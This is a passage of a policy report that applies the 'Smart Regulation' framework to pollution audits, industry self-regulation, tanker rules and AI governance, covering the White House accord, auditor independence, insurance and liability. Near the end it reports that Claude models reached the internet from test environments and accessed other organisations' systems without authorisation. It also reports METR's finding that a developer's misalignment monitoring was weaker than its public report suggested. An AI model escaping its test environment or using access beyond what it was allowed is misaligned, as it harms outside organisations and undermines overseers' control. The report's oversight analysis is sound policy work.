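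The ordinary audits were misleading. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their chimney smoke, but the rechecks found that 59 percent did. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but only 19 percent of the rechecks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

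The reformed system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the estimate depends partly on a few very high readings in the ordinary group. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the very high readings were genuine.

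The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Because the auditors provided information and the government imposed the penalties, better audits might achieve much less where the regulator rarely acts on them.

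The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomly compare audits with and without it. The changes also support one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some rechecks. A permanent version would need a source of money, since the researchers raised the central fund for the study.

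### Responsible Care

An industry association has better access to its members than most outsiders do, and Gunningham and Sinclair hoped that the chemical industry's Responsible Care program could supplement government regulation. The program also extended beyond its members, since one of its codes called for chemical companies to put pressure on their suppliers.

Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, called the programme far-reaching and sophisticated, but found that it suffered from collective action problems, in which each firm's interest differs from the industry's. Every chemical company benefits if the public trusts the industry, even if it does nothing to earn that trust. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies three such problems. Poor performers may join to benefit from the programme's reputation (adverse selection),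 members may make less effort after joining because the whole industry shares the damage to its reputation if one of them fails (moral hazard), and other firms can stay out and still benefit (free riding).

Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes at American trade associations, found that associations imposed them only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. A bad reputation gives the industry as a whole a reason to act, but it gives the association little power over individual members, because firms can enjoy many of the benefits of its lobbying without belonging to it.

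*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme's shared norms were enough to overcome these problems. Members' disappointing record suggested they were not, and the paper concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The chemical industry as a whole was getting cleaner at the time, but Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that this was mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

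The programme also fell short on openness. The industry association had invited the public to "track us", so campaigners telephoned 187 member facilities in 25 states to ask seven basic questions. *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998), a report by the American campaign network PIRG, says the callers could not reach anyone to answer at 72 facilities, or 39 percent. PIRG was hardly neutral, and the calls did not measure pollution. But outsiders need to know what a plant does before they can put pressure on it.

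By 2002 the industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The Gujarat results suggest that it matters who chooses and pays the verifiers. King and Lenox's findings are evidence against Responsible Care as it first operated, and against the idea that peer pressure alone would make it work. They are weaker evidence against the audited version that Gunningham and Sinclair proposed, or against schemes backed by a regulator, such as INPO.

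### Public data and certified timber

The US Toxic Release Inventory puts outsiders in a better position than PIRG's callers. Firms must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals, and the government publishes the figures. Investors can then compare companies, and campaigners can name the worst local polluters without the firms' cooperation.

Gunningham and Sinclair cite James Hamilton's 1995 study of how journalists and the stock market reacted to Toxics Release Inventory data. They conclude that only compulsory disclosure allowed investors to take toxic releases into account in share prices, rewarding cleaner firms and penalising dirtier ones. Investors who don't care about the environment may still penalise a heavy polluter because they expect it to face lawsuits, clean-up costs or stricter regulation, so part of the sanction still comes from the law. A fall in a firm's share price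 does not show that it went on to pollute less. Firms also supply the figures themselves, so the inventory's reliability depends on how well their reports are checked.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) relies much less on government. It sets standards for managing forests and approves the certifiers who decide whether a forest meets them. Certified producers can sell their timber to buyers who want proof that it comes from a well-managed forest. Groups of corporate buyers strengthen the demand, and boycotts are the most severe sanction. In their 2017 chapter, Gunningham and Sinclair describe the scheme as run by outsiders at every level of the pyramid, although government endorsement or purchasing could help it.

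The FSC's power depends on buyers who care about certification. A producer without such buyers loses little by staying out, and a landowner who clears a forest for farming may have no timber buyers to lose. The FSC also has to monitor its certifiers. Duflo and colleagues list timber among the markets that use outside auditors, and point out that in such markets the audited firm normally chooses and pays the auditor. Approving certifiers provides some protection, but Gujarat's auditors were officially certified too. Unannounced rechecks of certified forests would be a stronger safeguard.

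### Oil tankers

Shipping is the book's clearest example of outsiders succeeding where government alone had failed. Tankers used to discharge oil at sea, and an international treaty required states to penalise deliberate spills. Gunningham and Sinclair draw on Ronald Mitchell's 1994 study, which found these penalties almost entirely ineffective. States could rarely detect a spill on the open ocean, and some lacked the resources or the political will to enforce the rules.

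A later rule required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast, the seawater that keeps an empty ship stable, so that the water would not mix with oil left in the cargo tanks. The equipment was expensive, but the rule was very successful. Shipowners depended on shipbuilders, insurers and classification societies (the private bodies that certify ships as soundly built), none of which had any interest in helping an owner avoid the rule.

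All three conditions were present. A missing tank is much easier to detect than a spill at night, and an owner would struggle to operate a tanker that nobody will build, certify or insure. These businesses did not need to care about the sea, because following the rule cost them little. However, the example does not fit well with the book's preference for flexible measures, because government got this help through a technology standard.

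Michael Bloor and colleagues were more doubtful about shipping in general. Their 2006 article, "Unicorn among the cedars", questions whether smart regulation of the global industry can be effective. Gunningham and Sinclair cited the article in 2017 when listing shipping among the fields where European regulators have invoked smart regulation, but they did not discuss these doubts.

Mitchell's evidence does not remove those doubts, because it concerns equipment that a surveyor can see. Crew fatigue and poor maintenance are harder to observe, and they can change between inspections. Shipowners can also choose among competing insurers and classification societies, so a strict one may lose business to a lenient one, as an honest auditor could in Gujarat.

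## Standards, audits, insurance and liability for AI

Few writers on AI have used the book directly. Roger Clarke (2019), in *Regulatory Alternatives for AI*, drew on it and other literature to list criteria for designing and judging regulatory regimes. When he applied them to AI, he gave particular weight to open procedures, the interests of everyone affected, clear mechanisms and enforcement.

Clarke thought self-regulation needs a strong industry structure and outsiders powerful enough to keep the industry honest. AI had neither, because many of its firms were small, unstable and short-lived. He expected legislation to be slow and powerful lobbies to shape it. He settled on co-regulation, in which parliament sets the principles, penalties and enforcement powers, and representatives of all the affected groups negotiate detailed codes. If the negotiations fail, government can impose a code,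 which is a form of sequencing. Clarke conceded that successful examples are hard to find. In his view, Australia's enforceable codes for broadcasting and telecommunications had failed to control conduct that the public regards as unacceptable.

Clarke's picture of the industry now fits the most advanced AI less well. Only six companies signed the main American agreement of 2026, and a serious accident at one could turn the public against them all, as it could for the nuclear operators that created INPO. But a few very rich companies may also have more influence over legislation, which was Clarke's other worry.

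Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, compares smart regulation with the approach of the European Union's AI Act. The Act bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, and leaves low-risk uses largely alone. Fry objects that risk normally means probability multiplied by impact, and that nobody can calculate either for some harms that advanced models might cause. Fry also argues that the Act's risk categories reflect their drafters' values and overlook harms to marginalised groups.

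Fry mentions smart regulation only under future research, citing Gunningham and Sinclair's 2017 chapter. Risk-based and smart regulation both try to save regulators' effort. A risk-based regulator concentrates on the most dangerous activities, while smart regulation also recruits outsiders and escalates when firms do not respond. Fry does not develop this into a design for AI. The objection about incalculable harm also applies to smart regulation, because officials who cannot estimate a harm will struggle to decide how large a buffer zone to leave before it.

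### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, have a more detailed proposal, which they first released in 2019. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry lacks the democratic authority to make choices that affect everyone. Their solution has four steps:

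1. Government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each AI company must buy the services of one of them, though it may choose which and may switch.
4. Government audits the private regulators and can suspend or revoke their licences.

The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and the licence is supposed to stop them from competing on leniency. In the book's terms, they are surrogate regulators whose customers must hire one. Their power to impose sanctions also comes from government, which can authorise them to collect fines or impose requirements.

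The risk of losing their certification did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest, and private regulators of AI could fail in the same way. Hadfield and Clark accept that the threat to a regulator's licence must be realistic, and that government therefore needs the expertise to test what private regulators achieve. Government can do this for self-driving cars by counting accidents, but for catastrophic risks it would have nothing to count until the harm was done.

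Hadfield and Clark's own example of biological weapons runs into this difficulty. By a set date, developers would have to hire a licensed company to attack their models' safeguards, a practice called red teaming. A government-appointed expert group would decide whether the company's work "warrants high confidence" that a model could not help non-state actors to make dangerous toxins. Hadfield and Clark expect more specific requirements to follow, but at first the system would depend on the experts' judgement. It would also need enough customers to support several competing regulators, which is doubtful if only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

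### The White House accord

Clarke, Fry, and Hadfield and Clark do not assess the American measures of December 2026. The assessment from here on is this report's own and applies the criteria in *Smart Regulation* to those measures.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

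The layers resemble the "three lines of defence" that Fry describes in Australian finance, where managers control risks, a separate team challenges them, and independent reviewers report every year. Australian banks also answer to a financial regulator, but the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

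These dates make the accord easier to check than most voluntary schemes. A missed deadline would make a good trigger, but the accord attaches no consequence to missing one. It says only that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. That threat is not explicit, defined or written into legislation, so the accord is closer to the American greenhouse agreements than to Australia's HCFC scheme.

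The administration has also moved towards reviewing models before their release. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, an executive order of June 2026 provides for a 30-day review. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, and Trump delayed signing it after industry objected. Because participation is voluntary, the order gives officials information but no sanction to apply.

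### Who audits the models

The accord's auditors have a clear task, but the arrangements around them are closer to Gujarat's ordinary system than to the reformed one:

| | White House accord | Hadfield and Clark | Gujarat's reformed audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The AI company | The AI company, from those with a licence | Researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The AI company | The AI company | A central fund |
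| Who checks the auditor | Nobody specified | Government | Engineering colleges, by repeating measurements |
| After a bad finding | The company's board oversees repairs | The private regulator can impose penalties, if authorised | The state regulator can impose penalties |

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in demanding standards for auditors, but her objection is specific. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main dangers. Customers could then mistake a limited report for a general endorsement.

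Part of the Gujarat remedy would transfer easily to AI. The six companies could pay into a common fund, an independent body could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat a sample of the tests. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can both test an advanced model and judge a company's internal controls. Desai thinks the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess all of it.

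Access matters as much as independence. An auditor who can only use a finished model, as a customer would, learns little about how the company monitors it during training. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) call for deep and secure access to non-public information, so that auditors can check a company's claims as well as test its products. They define four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. These levels would let the public see how much an audit had covered. In Mascellino's account, the accord's four layers include no comparable level of assurance and no right of access for auditors.

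In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published an outside review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It judged Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

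An outsider who read only the public report would have missed that last point, which supports giving auditors confidential access. METR could publish its criticism but could not require better monitoring, whereas Gujarat's auditors reported to an agency that could cut off a plant's electricity. An AI company's board can order fixes, and an embarrassing report may push it to do so, but the board also answers to shareholders who gain from an early release.

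### Insurance against AI disasters

An insurer can regulate AI companies only if it covers them. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that insurers including W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer doesn't pay for accidents it has excluded, so it has no reason to visit the client or reward its precautions. Exclusions may still make a business more careful with AI, because it bears the loss itself.

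Very large losses are also a problem for insurance. Anthropic itself has said that an AI catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity to pay. A limit on cover also weakens the insurer's incentive to encourage prevention. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $200 billion disaster, and its insurer would pay at most $10 billion. A measure that halves the chance would reduce expected harm by $100 million a year, but would reduce the insurer's expected payout by only $5 million. The insurer could not afford to discount the premium by more than that, even if the measure's benefit to society far exceeded its cost.

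Trout thinks AI developers take too little care without insurance, partly because they compete to release models quickly, and so meet his condition for insurance to reduce harm. He proposes a narrow mandate that would require them to insure against catastrophic risks and leave routine ones to ordinary policies. The mandate would encourage developers to form a specialised insurer or a mutual, which its policyholders own. It would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a captive leaves the risk with that company.

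A mutual would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety, the same interest that helped INPO. It would also have few clients to inspect and no need to undercut competitors on price. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), stands to gain from demand for insurance.

AIUC also certifies AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Desai describes a joint scheme with the American accountants' body AICPA that combines an established audit of a firm's controls with quarterly tests of its agents. These tests could give an insurer the information it usually lacks. They suit businesses that deploy agents and want to reassure their customers, but they are not evidence that insurers can judge the risk of a disaster from the next generation of models.

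Daniel Schwarcz, who co-wrote the earlier critique of regulation by insurance, and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability or insurance will do much for AI safety. Their paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), draws on experience with cybersecurity. Cyber insurers have struggled to find out which precautions work and to assess their clients' security, even though they had many claims to learn from. An insurer of AI catastrophes would have almost none. A mutual with deep access to a few developers might learn more than a cyber insurer learns from a questionnaire, but it would still have to set its premiums largely by expert judgement. Trout's proposal is therefore better as an addition to safety rules than as a replacement for them.

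### Liability and the campaigners' lawsuit

American AI developers already face ordinary liability under state law, mainly for negligence and defective products. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The companies in the case agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. Clarke had warned that this kind of uncertainty about how courts will apply existing law can deter innovators, and that people who suffer harm find the courts slow, expensive or out of reach.

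Under liability, officials don't have to choose the right precaution, and the law applies even to companies that have not signed any agreement. But a victim must usually trace the harm to a particular developer, which is hard when a model has passed through several businesses before someone misuses it. The threat of liability is also weakest for the largest disasters, because a bankrupt developer can pay only what it has.

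Campaign groups have tried to use the courts before any disaster occurs. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

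A surrogate regulator needs an interest, inside information and a sanction. The groups plainly have the interest, but they have little inside information and rely on the companies' public statements. They also need a judge to impose the sanction, which may be difficult to get. Since 2004 California has generally required private plaintiffs under its unfair competition law to have lost money or property. A court may also hesitate to order the remedy because it is drastic, like a bank's power to foreclose on a polluter. Even a failed suit could reveal documents or make the companies more willing to accept milder rules. But it could also lead executives to say less about the dangers of their products, which would leave outsiders with less information.

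The European Union starts from binding law. Under the AI Act, as Fry explains, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, and its provider must manage its risks for as long as it is in use. Providers can carry out many of these assessments themselves, so the problem of independence remains. Most high-risk duties were originally set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Separate duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with the Commission's power to fine their providers due to start a year later. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the new Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. Courts may presume a defect where technical complexity makes it excessively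 difficult to prove. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier.

### Between persuasion and the courts

The American mix has plenty at the base of the pyramid, in the accord, the voluntary reviews and the companies' own policies, but less in the middle. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Its penalties of up to $1 million per violation are real but small for companies of this size. Auditors can embarrass a company, and insurers could raise its premiums if they covered the risk. When INPO's letters failed, it could turn to a regulator with the power to close a nuclear plant. Neither the accord nor the June order gives a federal agency the power to stop a dangerous model, so the peak consists mainly of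 lawsuits with unpredictable outcomes.

Government could introduce some intermediate measures without a general AI statute. As a large customer, it could buy only from developers whose auditors meet published standards of independence and access. It could also agree with developers on which incidents would trigger compulsory outside testing. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own. Another such incident after an agreed date could be a trigger. At present, companies disclose these incidents voluntarily, and disclosure has no set consequence.

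There is a serious case for keeping AI standards voluntary for now. Nobody yet knows which technical controls work best, and a detailed statute could lock in poor ones. Hadfield and Clark argue that government lacks technical skill, which matters most for models that change every few months. Companies can write internal standards by the end of January, while a legislature might need years. A company that expects punishment for every disclosure may also stop looking for problems. Smart Regulation recommends the least interventionist measure that works, which supports voluntary standards wherever mistakes are reversible.

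Smart Regulation gives much less support to gradual escalation where harm could be catastrophic. Gunningham and Sinclair reject it in those cases and want a binding minimum from the start. Their 2017 wording limits this exception to "imminent" danger, and METR's finding that the risk was probably low could suggest that there is time to escalate gradually. But METR's main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, and those capabilities are growing. If a law and a competent agency take two years to establish, waiting until models are capable enough to be dangerous would mean two years of dangerous models without either in place.

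A binding minimum could require independent audits with adequate access, prompt reports of serious incidents, and a pause in training or release when an agreed danger sign appears, with an agency able to enforce all three. It need not prescribe how to train or test a model, so companies could choose their own methods and go beyond the minimum. The internal standards due in January could provide a first draft of the technical detail, because by then each company will have had to decide what it considers the minimum for itself.
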